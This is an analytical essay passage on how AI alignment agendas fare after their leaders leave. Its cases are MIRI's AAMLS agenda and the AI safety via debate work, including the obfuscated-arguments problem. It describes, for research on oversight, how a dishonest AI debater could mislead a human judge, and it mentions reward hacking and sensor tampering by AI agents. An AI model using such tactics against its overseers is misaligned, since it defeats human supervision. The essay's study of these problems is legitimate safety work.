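When a journal retracts a paper as unsound, related work becomes less promising, but most researchers in the area stay. This is close to the reverse of losing a leader by chance. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman, Krieger and Murray (2015) used PubMed's algorithm to find papers closely related to more than 1,100 retracted ones. After a retraction, citations to these related papers showed a lasting fall of 5% to 10% relative to matched controls. New papers and funding in the affected areas also fell.

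The penalty was larger when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct than when it involved an honest mistake, though the field lost a result in both cases. The extra penalty suggests that researchers also avoid areas with a damaged reputation, or that they begin to doubt other results from the same people. So a retraction isn't a pure test of how researchers respond to lost promise.

Coauthors' output falls by 5% to 8% after a death, and citations to neighbouring papers fall by 5% to 10% after a retraction. Both kinds of loss do measurable harm, but we can't tell from these similar percentages which is more likely to end an agenda, because output and citations are different measures and the causes differ in strength. A death removes a leader completely, whereas a retraction usually removes one result among many. A proof that an agenda's central method can't work would do much more harm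 than a typical retraction.

### Why anyone takes over

Open-source software offers some evidence on why people replace a lost leader. In the 2019 study of abandoned GitHub projects, 41% survived after their core developers left. That rate can't show how the departures affected the projects, because most of the developers presumably chose to leave, and some may have left because their project was failing.

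The study's survey of the people who took over is more useful here. Most knew the project was at risk when they began to contribute. They contributed mainly because they used the software themselves, and their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code.

A research agenda rarely has users in this sense. The nearest equivalent is a researcher whose own project depends on the agenda's next result. Such a researcher has a reason to continue the work regardless of loyalty to the champion or the agenda's reputation. If nobody needs the result yet, only the agenda's promise can attract a successor. However, anyone can work on a published problem without permission, although the unwritten knowledge behind it may be harder to obtain.

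### Would alignment behave the same way?

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields where people collaborate differently. American medical schools and academic medical centres alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and a typical subfield in the study contained dozens of papers by people who had never worked with the star. Many alignment agendas have fewer than ten full-time people, most of whom may have written papers with the champion.

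That difference alone could reverse the result. Suppose people other than the champion publish ten papers a year on an agenda, nine of them by former coauthors. If the life-science percentages applied, the coauthors would lose almost two papers a year and strangers would add less than a tenth of one. Total output would fall by about 18%, instead of rising by 5%. With the same percentages, the total falls whenever former coauthors write more than about 29% of the papers. The percentages may well differ in alignment, but the calculation shows why a finding that subfields recover on average gives a small group little reason to expect that it will recover too.

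The newcomers in the life sciences were established scientists from neighbouring subfields who could move without learning a new profession. An alignment agenda that uses the ordinary methods of machine learning has many such neighbours, while one with its own mathematics may have almost none. Closely knit subfields in the life sciences seemed to attract fewer newcomers even after the star had died, and an agenda with its own vocabulary and a handful of contributors who mostly cite one another looks more like those subfields.

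The champion of a small agenda may also lack the kind of fame that keeps outsiders away. The subfields that gained most had lost scientists with exceptional funding and citations. If outsiders avoid an agenda because they have never heard of it or doubt that it will work, the champion's exit removes no barrier for them. The agenda would then suffer the coauthors' losses without the newcomers' gains.

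Azoulay and colleagues also expect succession to depend on the type of research. They think access rules will probably favour insiders where the work needs costly equipment, and that change may be smoother where people work alone or in very small groups. Alignment includes both kinds of work. An agenda that requires access to a company's most capable models may pass to a colleague at the same company or to nobody, while a theoretical agenda is open to anyone who can follow the mathematics.

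A voluntary exit can also lower other people's opinion of the work, which a sudden death doesn't do. Studies of deaths measure only the loss of the person, so they may understate the harm a voluntary exit does. The retractions suggest that a lower opinion of the work could matter, since retracting one paper reduced interest in related work.

Yet a champion who leaves can still influence the agenda. She can advise successors, review their drafts, explain why an old attempt failed and come back if the work revives, all of which would make her exit less harmful than a death. But she can also start a rival agenda, hire her former colleagues for it and argue in public that the old one was a mistake. The life-science studies can't show which of these influences is stronger, because the leaders in them had died and could do none of these things.

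Exogenous losses in alignment itself would be better evidence, but they are rare, and the closure of an institution removes more than the champion.

These effects may also appear too slowly to detect in alignment. In the life sciences, the coauthors' losses took three or four years to become clear, and the newcomers took about five to make up for them. Alignment agendas may not last that long, if Gavin is right that the live ones changed completely within five years. Two years after an agenda's champion left, it would be too early to see most of the effects in these studies. By the time they could appear, the field may have moved on for reasons unrelated to the exit.

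## How much do researchers' stated reasons prove?

A researcher who champions an agenda and then leaves it by choice can explain why, unlike a scientist who dies suddenly. Her explanation may be honest but mistaken, or true of her but not of her colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, launched an agenda in 2016 and cut it back a year later, and this case is unusually well documented. The agenda's lead, Jessica Taylor, left MIRI in 2017. Shortly before MIRI announced her departure, she published her reasons for no longer working on the agenda.

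### Eight problems

MIRI's older agenda, agent foundations, seeks a general theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. The new one, Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems (AAMLS), asked how people could safely use much more powerful versions of existing machine learning systems. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight problems:

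1. Inductive ambiguity identification: getting a system to notice when its training data leave the right answer open.
2. Robust human imitation: getting it to copy people who are doing difficult tasks.
3. Informed oversight: training it to act in ways that help an overseer judge its work.
4. Generalisable environmental goals: giving it goals about the world, not about its own sensor readings.
5. Conservative concepts: teaching it concepts that leave out odd and borderline examples.
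6. Impact measures: rewarding it for avoiding side effects.
7. Mild optimisation: getting it to stop once it has achieved a goal well enough.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: removing its default incentives to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

To illustrate the first problem, Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army that trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because it had learned to measure brightness. Every Soviet tank had been photographed on a sunny day and every American one on a cloudy day. A system that solved the problem would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and would ask a person before guessing.

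One approach is active learning, in which the system keeps every hypothesis that fits its training data and requests labels for the pictures on which those hypotheses disagree. Here "American tank" and "dark picture" both fit, and one labelled photograph of an American tank in sunshine rules out the second. The method works best when the hypotheses are simple and new examples resemble the old ones. It may fail if the Soviets find out about the network and disguise their tanks. Another method, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers that, under certain assumptions, contains the right one about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues wanted far stronger guarantees, such as that the system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

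Mild optimisation addresses the separate worry that, if a system's objective only roughly matches what people want, the highest-scoring plan may exploit the mismatch. A plan that is merely good may be safer. Taylor proposed a formal version of this idea, the quantiliser, before the agenda appeared. It starts from a probability distribution over actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a human worker might choose. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, q. If q is a tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for the human worker, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. In general the limit is 1/q, so a smaller q allows higher scores but weakens the guarantee. Somebody still has to supply the safe distribution, and a tenfold rise in the risk of a rare disaster may be unacceptable.

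### The dated record

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI released the agenda on 27 July 2016. In the accompanying post, *New paper*, MIRI committed to splitting its time about equally between AAMLS and agent foundations. It also promised that news of a breakthrough in logical uncertainty, the study of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted, would follow within weeks. MIRI published that result, called logical induction, on 12 September. Taylor and Andrew Critch, two of the four people who wrote the AAMLS agenda, had also worked on it.

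By March 2017 Critch had started a two-year stint at a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley (Future of Life Institute, *MIRI March 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). In the same newsletter MIRI publicised a talk in which Taylor explained the AAMLS agenda, so readers had good reason to think she was working on it. At the end of that month MIRI (2017) announced that it had hired Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff from Google. It described Eisenstat's focus as the foundations of reasoning and agency, which is closer to the older agenda.

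Taylor gave her reasons in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), a post on a research forum that MIRI ran. The post dates from between April and mid-June 2017, because it lists her activities up to April and Bensinger's *June 2017 Newsletter* (2017) listed it as new on 16 June. Taylor dated the last two activities 2016, but they come after entries for late 2016, so she must have meant 2017.

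MIRI announced the changes to its team on 4 July. Timelines Wiki summarises the announcement as a decision to scale back AAMLS because Taylor and a third author, Patrick LaVictoire, were leaving and Critch was taking leave. MIRI wrote in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that its priorities had "shifted somewhat", reflecting the arrival of four full-time researchers and the departure of Taylor and LaVictoire. It also reported its largest donation to date, $1.01 million.

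In December 2017, MIRI expected to spend roughly $1.9 million for the year, below its forecast of $2.1–2.5 million, and attributed the shortfall to higher turnover among research staff (MIRI 2017). In a review of 2017 published at the end of 2018, MIRI put the final figure just below $2.1 million and traced the largest deviation to the AAMLS researchers, who had moved to other projects "on good terms." It added that AAMLS work had so far been "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas, but that it still thought the problems highly important and revisited them regularly.

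MIRI gave no technical reason for its changed priorities in the July newsletter, so anyone who read only that would conclude that the exits had caused the change. According to Taylor, though, the trouble came months earlier.

### Taylor's reasons, one by one

Taylor wrote that she was officially the lead on AAMLS but had mostly done other things. Around September 2016 she worked on logical induction. In November and December she studied why the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed. In January and February she worked on the "benign induction problem", which concerns prediction methods that could produce subagents with their own aims. From February to April she thought about social epistemology and strategy.

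She therefore left the agenda during the autumn of 2016, while she still had the job and the title. Dating her exit from MIRI's staff announcement would put it more than half a year too late, and would wrongly count the slow months before July as a decline that happened while she was still actively championing the agenda.

Her main reason was that the problems were very difficult. She and her colleagues had mostly picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong intuition that progress was possible. For environmental goals, the argument was that existing methods were flawed and humans somehow did better, so a better method ought to exist. In logical uncertainty, by contrast, she thought researchers could have had a strong intuition, even before logical induction, that some method would work in the limit. Thinking about the AAMLS problems had slightly improved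 her understanding of them, but that understanding was still vague and had led to no concrete progress.

This is a stall, one of the four ways an agenda can lose promise. But an agenda can only stall if people keep working on it, and Taylor's other activities account for about seven of the nine months between the end of July 2016 and the end of April 2017. She mentioned that other researchers had also thought about the problems, but didn't say for how long. Some of the slow progress must therefore be due to her absence. She said the difficulty of the problems had "perhaps" led her to other work. That can't fully explain the first diversion, because MIRI had already promised the logical induction result when it launched AAMLS.

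One line of work, on inductive ambiguity identification, had produced several forum posts and now looked to her like a dead end. This is the closest she came to reporting a refutation, but it concerned only one approach to one of the eight problems, and she was not highly confident of it. She offered no proof or counterexample that would have given others a reason to stop.

She also admitted to a strong preference for theory. With agent foundations, she felt she could recognise a good solution when she saw one. Most AAMLS problems had no such standard, and it wasn't clear that the problem of environmental goals could be stated in recognisable mathematical terms at all. This objection is partly about how well the work suited her, and Taylor herself was unsure whether other safety researchers should share her preference. The quantiliser shows that her kind of theory had already produced a result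 on at least one of the eight problems, though it may have had little more to offer.

She expected the other projects to pay off better, which is a relative judgment, and logical induction had just made the older agenda look unusually productive.

The remaining reasons are too general to explain why AAMLS in particular shrank. Taylor had come to doubt every agenda she knew of, including agent foundations, because each contained "impossible" problems or ignored large parts of the whole problem. But MIRI kept agent foundations going and hired for it. She had also concluded that the essential problems were philosophically confused as well as mathematically hard, but two of her three examples were outside AAMLS. She had previously counted outsiders' ability to understand her research in the agenda's favour, but now gave it less weight.

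She still recommended the paper, and she advised newcomers with a machine learning background to start with several lists of problems, including this one. This advice suggests she didn't think the agenda had been refuted.

### What MIRI thought before she left

Taylor gave her account after she had turned to other work, so MIRI's assessments from before it announced her exit are a useful check. Each year MIRI graded its progress in several areas from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and forecast the next year's grade. It classed most AAMLS research under error tolerance or value specification. The table shows the grades for these areas from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), with the area that included logical induction for comparison.

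| Area | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, recorded the 2017 forecasts on 21 March, over three months before the announcement. Both areas that contained AAMLS work had fallen short in 2016, and he expected little from either in 2017. This supports Taylor's account that progress was poor well before July.

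Soares's forecasts, though, combined how easy he thought progress would be with how many hours MIRI was going to invest, so they don't measure promise alone. If he knew that the lead was busy elsewhere, he would have predicted limited progress even on an easy agenda. The 2016 grades also cover work unrelated to AAMLS, which existed for only five months of that year. The low 2015 grades can't reflect anything Taylor did or didn't do as the agenda's lead, and they suggest that MIRI was already finding these areas hard when it built a new agenda around them.

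MIRI never published 2017 grades for the two areas. By the end of that year it had reorganised its categories and placed most of AAMLS under "robust delegation", which covers how to hand a task to another agent and be sure it stays aligned. Robust delegation scored 4 for 2017, against a forecast of 1. But according to the review, this was mostly due to work outside the eight problems, so the score is not evidence that AAMLS recovered.

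Neither a lack of money nor a change in when MIRI expected advanced AI to arrive explains the cut. MIRI had received a record donation and underspent its budget. It wrote in the same update that its staff had become more inclined to think that human-level AI would arrive before 2035 and would share features with current machine learning. MIRI had designed AAMLS for that scenario, so this change should have raised the agenda's priority.

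MIRI was also able to hire four researchers in 2017, while AAMLS was losing its authors, and it made agent foundations its main public line of work. If MIRI had thought AAMLS highly promising and lacked only a leader for it, it would probably have looked for one. This evidence is indirect, because new researchers bring their own interests and MIRI had recruited at least two of the four before it announced the departures.

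Taylor probably would not have continued the agenda herself had she stayed at MIRI, because she had already moved to other problems and had lost faith in fixed agendas. The same may not be true of LaVictoire. Taylor stressed that she spoke only for herself, so her post is not evidence of why he or Critch left. If either of them had been doing most of the remaining work, his exit could have turned a slow agenda into a nearly inactive one. AAMLS had probably lost much of its perceived promise by the spring of 2017, but the evidence can't rule out that such an exit also had a smaller effect.

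### The experimentalist who never came

Taylor's remark about theory raises the possibility that the agenda was sound but needed someone who liked running experiments, and that MIRI never found that person. One counterfactual, then, is that the agenda's champion hands it over to someone with different skills instead of staying.

In the spring of 2017, MIRI was seeking software engineers to prototype and test safety ideas related to machine learning, and by December it had hired two. But MIRI pursued new research directions that suited coding experiments, and it kept much of that work private. Either it preferred those directions to AAMLS on their merits or it had nobody left to lead AAMLS. Work on some AAMLS problems may also have continued in private.

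Researchers elsewhere took up several of the eight problems under other names. Informed oversight is closely related to what is now called scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, for example, proposed training two systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Machine learning researchers have written a great deal about detecting inputs unlike the training data, a problem that overlaps with inductive ambiguity identification. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the Alignment Research Center took up a problem close to environmental goals. It imagined a system that guards a diamond and could tamper with the camera watching the diamond, and asked how to make the system report what it knows about the diamond itself. The survey of the field published in December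 2025 still had an entry on mild optimisation, and impact measures now have their own literature.

These problems did therefore yield progress, and much of it came from experiments, as the rival explanation would predict. But the later work is weaker evidence about AAMLS than it looks. In its launch post, MIRI had already matched informed oversight and ambiguity identification with similar problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda whose lead authors included researchers at Google, so work on them would probably have gone ahead without AAMLS. Most of the later work also aims at systems that do better on average. A good detector of unfamiliar images, for example, reduces mistakes but comes nowhere near ruling them out, whereas Taylor and colleagues were looking for guarantees that would hold for systems far more capable than any they could test.

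Timing is a further difficulty, because many experiments on oversight depend on language models that can argue, write code and follow instructions, which did not exist in 2017. An experimentalist who joined MIRI that year would have had much simpler systems to work with, and might have given up as Taylor did. The rival explanation is plausible for some of the eight problems, if we allow a few years for such models to appear. It is much less convincing for the agenda as MIRI wrote it, which demanded extreme reliability.

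### How leavers' reasons go wrong

The reasons people give for leaving a job often change later. Zarandona and Camuso's *A Study of Exit Interviews* (1985) compared what people told their employer as they left with what they said 18 months afterwards. At the exit interview, 38% blamed pay and benefits and 4% blamed their supervisor. In the follow-up, 12% blamed pay and 24% blamed their supervisor. Pay is a safe thing to complain about for people who may need a reference or want to avoid a quarrel in their last week.

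The later answers aren't necessarily the true ones, since 18 months is long enough to forget a pay dispute or develop a grudge. But the study does show that one person can give two quite different explanations, and that the earlier one tends to be more polite. In a research group, the polite explanation is likely to be technical or personal, such as "the problems were hard", because a complaint like "my manager took my collaborators away" might offend someone.

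People can also be wrong about their own motives even when they aren't trying to please anyone. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A researcher who switches projects because a colleague is excited about the new one may likewise come up with a respectable reason afterwards.

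Hindsight makes stated reasons even less reliable, because once an agenda has produced little, difficulty is a more flattering explanation than neglect. When Taylor wrote her post, she already knew that she had spent most of the period on other things and that the agenda had gone nowhere. She might have judged this choice "mostly correct" because it was, or because she wanted to think so.

MIRI's phrase "on good terms" is a courtesy from an employer to a departing researcher, and it would probably appear in a public review unless relations had broken down completely. One colleague later recalled regular miscommunications with Taylor before she left. That might help to explain why she left MIRI, but it has little bearing on why she had stopped working on AAMLS months earlier. Her post addressed only why she stopped that work, so it shouldn't be read as an explanation of her departure.

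Researchers who leave a company sometimes face a legal or financial penalty for speaking candidly. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released former employees from most of the terms.

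Terms like these make a leaver's silence weaker evidence that she had no complaint. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the leavers who think their employer mishandled an agenda would say so if they were free to, but only one in twenty would say so under threat of losing their shares. Suppose also that leavers without such a complaint never make it. If a free leaver says nothing, the odds that she had no complaint double. If a leaver under threat says nothing, the odds rise by only about 5%, so her silence is almost worthless as evidence. The same is true of a statement limited to the permitted subjects. She could write that the problems were hard, but not that the company had denied her the computing power to work on them, so an agenda stopped by a real outside cause would look as if it had lost its promise.

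### Which statements deserve most weight

Early statements deserve more weight than late ones. The forecasts of March 2017 are therefore better evidence than Taylor's post, and her post is better evidence than the review MIRI published at the end of 2018. Taylor may well have already decided to leave when she wrote the post, since MIRI announced her departure at most about three months later. A grant application or progress report from October 2016 would be better evidence than any of these.

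Admissions against the speaker's own interest also deserve extra weight. Taylor conceded that the arrangement had made "the official story somewhat misleading", which embarrassed her as the lead and MIRI as her employer, and brought her no obvious benefit. Her claim that the problems were too hard was less embarrassing because it excused her, so it needs more support from other sources.

Her list of activities is also specific enough to check. MIRI published logical induction, which she co-authored, in September 2016, the month she gave. Its spring update named her as one of three people who had recently been working on the induction problem. Nobody can check in the same way whether she found the problems unrewarding because they were difficult, so the record confirms her account of when she stopped much better than her account of why.

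A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. MIRI's later verdict that AAMLS was less obviously tractable agrees with Taylor's, but it is only partly independent of hers. MIRI's researchers had their own experience of the problems, but when a MIRI staff member later explained online why the agenda had a low priority, he cited her post. The weak grades for 2015 and 2016 are more independent, because MIRI published them before her post.

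## What does it show if others take up the work, or do not?

Researchers can praise or dismiss an agenda with little effort, but working on it takes months. What able people do with an agenda after its champion leaves is therefore useful evidence of its promise. It had probably lost its promise if people who could have continued it looked closely and declined, but some promise had remained if they took it up and got results.

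A single success shows that the agenda could still produce something, but someone may decline to take it up only because they had better options. Suppose, with invented figures, that a qualified researcher who examines an agenda takes it up one time in five if it is promising and one time in twenty if it isn't. If two such people look and both decline, the odds that the agenda is unpromising rise by a factor of only 1.4. If twenty look and all decline, the factor is about 31, but that assumes they decided independently, and few alignment agendas have had twenty qualified people examine them. If nobody looked, the lack of uptake is no evidence of whether the agenda is promising.

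AI safety via debate is a good case for this test because several of its leading people moved on and the work also ran into a serious technical obstacle.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems whose answers people can't check unaided. Two AI agents, both trained to win a debate game, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know much less than either agent, picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty should be the winning strategy.

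In one example, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the two agents think will decide the question, not a full comparison of destinations.

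Another example shows how much work this can save. Alice says how many prime numbers are below about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After 20 divisions a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play and a judge who can make any quick check, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

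The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a simple image classifier as the judge, which saw only a few pixels of each handwritten digit. When two agents competed to choose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The dialogue systems of 2018 were too weak to test debates in ordinary language.

### The obfuscated-arguments problem

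Irving was still speaking for OpenAI's safety researchers on 24 April 2019 (Irving 2019, *Safety at OpenAI*). While at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes to test debate with people in place of the AI agents. He later moved to DeepMind, where, according to his online profile, he led the Scalable Alignment team.

People who knew physics debated physics problems, and judges who knew little physics decided who had won. Whenever a dishonest debater found a trick that worked, Barnes and her colleagues changed the rules. In a problem about melting icebergs, for example, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes only the ice and sometimes the ice plus an air bubble. For AI debaters, they designed cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to the later arguments, so it can't choose the meaning that would suit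 them.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a trick they could not fix. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a fatal error without either debater knowing where the error is.

In the prime-counting game, for example, suppose Bob knows that Alice's total is wrong but can't tell which half contains the mistake. He has to guess at each of the 20 divisions, so his chance of reaching the mistake is about one in a million. The judge almost always ends up checking a correct step, and Alice wins.

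Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of those two statements must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one could factor the number. The honest debater can use a standard test for primes to prove that factors exist without finding them. The dishonest debater replies that this proof must also contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two complicated arguments, and each debater insists that the other's is flawed but cannot say where.

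They thought a judge might see through this case, since the proof is much easier to check than the factoring. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every question they had studied, and the honest arguments were long and complicated too. To build one, the debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues for it and repeats the process. She ends up either defending something true or relying on false premises that make her answer easy to defend.

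Debate might still work for arguments that are short enough to search, or robust enough to survive a few errors. But Barnes and Christiano had hoped it would let people trust arguments far too long for anyone to check, and they now called that hope overly optimistic. The evidence was informal, and Barnes later said they hadn't established the problem firmly enough that others should necessarily believe in it.

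### Who stopped, and when

Within a few months of the December report, the people who had developed debate at OpenAI had left the company or changed topic. In April 2021 Barnes, who was still at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she no longer worked on debate. She thought the new problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". By then Christiano had left and was starting his own research organisation, and Amodei had left too and went on to run Anthropic.

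At OpenAI, the obstacle seems to have come first, so these exits probably don't explain the pause that followed. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano listed Irving only among the people who had given feedback, so the project was by then running without him, and the team had found and fixed several problems. In August 2026, Irving told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the team had been finding and fixing flaws quickly until "they stuck on that one". If effort stays high until a problem appears and then stops, the problem is a better explanation than the loss of a leader.

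Barnes and Christiano wrote that machine learning experiments or theory would probably suit their next questions better than experiments with people. Barnes's work on human debates might therefore have ended even if she had remained optimistic about the agenda.

Irving kept working on the agenda after he left OpenAI. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), he said he was still working towards debate. His team had trained a language model to support its claims with quotations, which would give debaters facts that a judge could check, and had used one language model to find another's failures. He admitted that he hadn't yet built the full system, with debates lasting many rounds. His word alone would be weak evidence, because people rarely say their own best-known idea has failed, but he could point to published papers on these components and was frank about how much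 remained uncertain.

The pause was clearest in the theory. A reading list from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes no theoretical work on debate between Barnes's 2020 post and a paper from November 2023. Three years is a long time in this field, but the drop didn't last, so debate paused rather than declined in the sense used here.

### What Irving and his colleagues did next

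Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras resumed the theoretical work in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They removed the 2018 proof's unrealistic assumption that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In their protocols a polynomial number is enough, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 2,500 steps (50 squared) instead of about a quadrillion (2 to the power of 50). The protocols also work for AI systems that behave partly at random.

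This was progress, but on a different problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be short while the version a human could judge is far too long to write out. The debaters then have to break the question into parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

In 2025 Irving, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras addressed the obstacle directly with a protocol called prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then has to choose a smaller claim whose estimate is wrong. In a simplified example, an argument has 1,000 independent steps, all necessary, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that the whole argument holds is then only 37%, so the judge has a reason to reject it even though nobody has found the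 error.

An honest prover whose argument is equally fragile would lose in the same way. The protocol's guarantee therefore covers only stable problems, where small changes to the estimates don't overturn the answer. UK AISI describes debate as a promising way to amplify human judgement, but Irving still said in August 2026 that there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists two further weaknesses of the prover–estimator protocol: its guarantees hold only on average, and they depend on a weaker notion of equilibrium than earlier protocols used. The paper presents a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees, but for the same class of stable problems.

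Irving's group also worked out how debate might be used in practice. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving outlined an argument that an AI company could make before letting an AI agent do research internally. The company would have to show that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that good play implies honesty, that the agent stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Barnes had stopped working on debate but still commented on the draft. Brown-Cohen, Irving and others then studied how much human judgement a debate needs, in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

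This work shows that the agenda could still produce results, but it isn't independent uptake. The person who came up with debate co-wrote nearly all of the work, and he had a strong reason to look for a way around the obstacle.

### What other groups did

People outside the original team began running experiments before work on the theory resumed. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues gave participants hard questions about a passage, along with an argument for each of two possible answers. The arguments did not make participants more accurate, and a version with a second round of arguments did no better.

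Later designs worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had human judges answer questions about stories they had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two debaters who had read the story, and 74% of the time after questioning a single adviser whose assigned answer might be wrong. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

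*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the debaters. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task they tried, but reliably beat an unaided judge only where the debaters had information the judge lacked.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a method in which the models work together to find exactly where they disagree, and debate did worse.

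| Study | Judge | With debate | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 84% | 74%, single adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 88% | 60%, no help |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker models | 76% | 48%, no help |
| Jiang and colleagues | Weaker models | 49.2% | 62.1%, collaboration |

The rows use different questions and models, so the change from 76% to 49.2% doesn't show that debate got worse over time.

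The results of three other 2026 papers are also mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model scores another's answers. With ordinary feedback, the trained model eventually learned to exploit the scorer and its accuracy collapsed. Debate prevented the collapse, though accuracy levelled off lower than with training on known correct answers. It is unclear whether the benefit extends to questions whose answers nobody can verify. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also supports using debate to produce training signals. It cites a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues in which debate did best of four oversight games, although every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* casts doubt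 on replacing human judges with weak models, as most large-scale training would need to do.

Some of the people who took up the work had ties to those who began it. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the Michael and Khan studies, called his group's agenda a "fork" of the earlier ideas and credited a collaborator at Anthropic, which Amodei runs. Ethan Perez, a co-author of the Khan study, had worked with Irving on the 2022 paper about finding language models' failures. The DeepMind team included Brown-Cohen. Such links are ordinary in a small field, but they make the studies weaker evidence than the same number of studies by unconnected researchers. Jiang's team shares no authors with the 2018 proposal or with Irving's main later papers on debate, and it argues for a different method.

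Most of these experiments also did not test the problem that the OpenAI team had got stuck on. Irving commented that later oversight experiments had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. A judge who does better on questions about a short story may still be unable to assess an argument whose error nobody can find. The experiments show that debate could still yield results, but they provide little evidence about whether it could do what its inventors originally wanted.

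### Why did the work pause?

The obstacle may explain why work on debate stopped at OpenAI, but not why nobody else continued the theory for three years. The 2023 protocols required mathematics, not better language models, so somebody could probably have found them in 2021. The agenda therefore still had some promise during the pause, at least for easier parts of the problem.

Work on the theory may have lacked people with the right skills. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras supplied some of those skills when they joined Irving, who had been spending much of his time on language models. If Christiano had stayed on debate, he might have found the protocols sooner, or he might have kept failing to overcome the obstacle. We can't tell from the dates which would have happened, or whether OpenAI's managers would have funded more work on debate if anyone had asked.

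The experimental half of the agenda had a separate reason to wait, because language models could not yet argue. Irving said in 2026 that even current models' reasoning breaks down after a few exchanges. Later success with better models doesn't show that the same experiments were worth trying in 2020.

Irving's later moves provide another comparison. He left DeepMind for UK AISI in December 2023, and wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he thought at the time he was setting technical safety research aside for policy. Other people still published experiments on debate in 2024, which suggests that the agenda no longer depended on him alone, though much of that work had probably begun before he moved. By 2025 he was working on debate again. He left AISI in 2026 for family reasons, which were unrelated to whether debate was promising. He remains an adviser there, and his new organisation also works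 on scalable oversight, so this too is a change of employer rather than a departure from the agenda.

### Five ways the test can mislead

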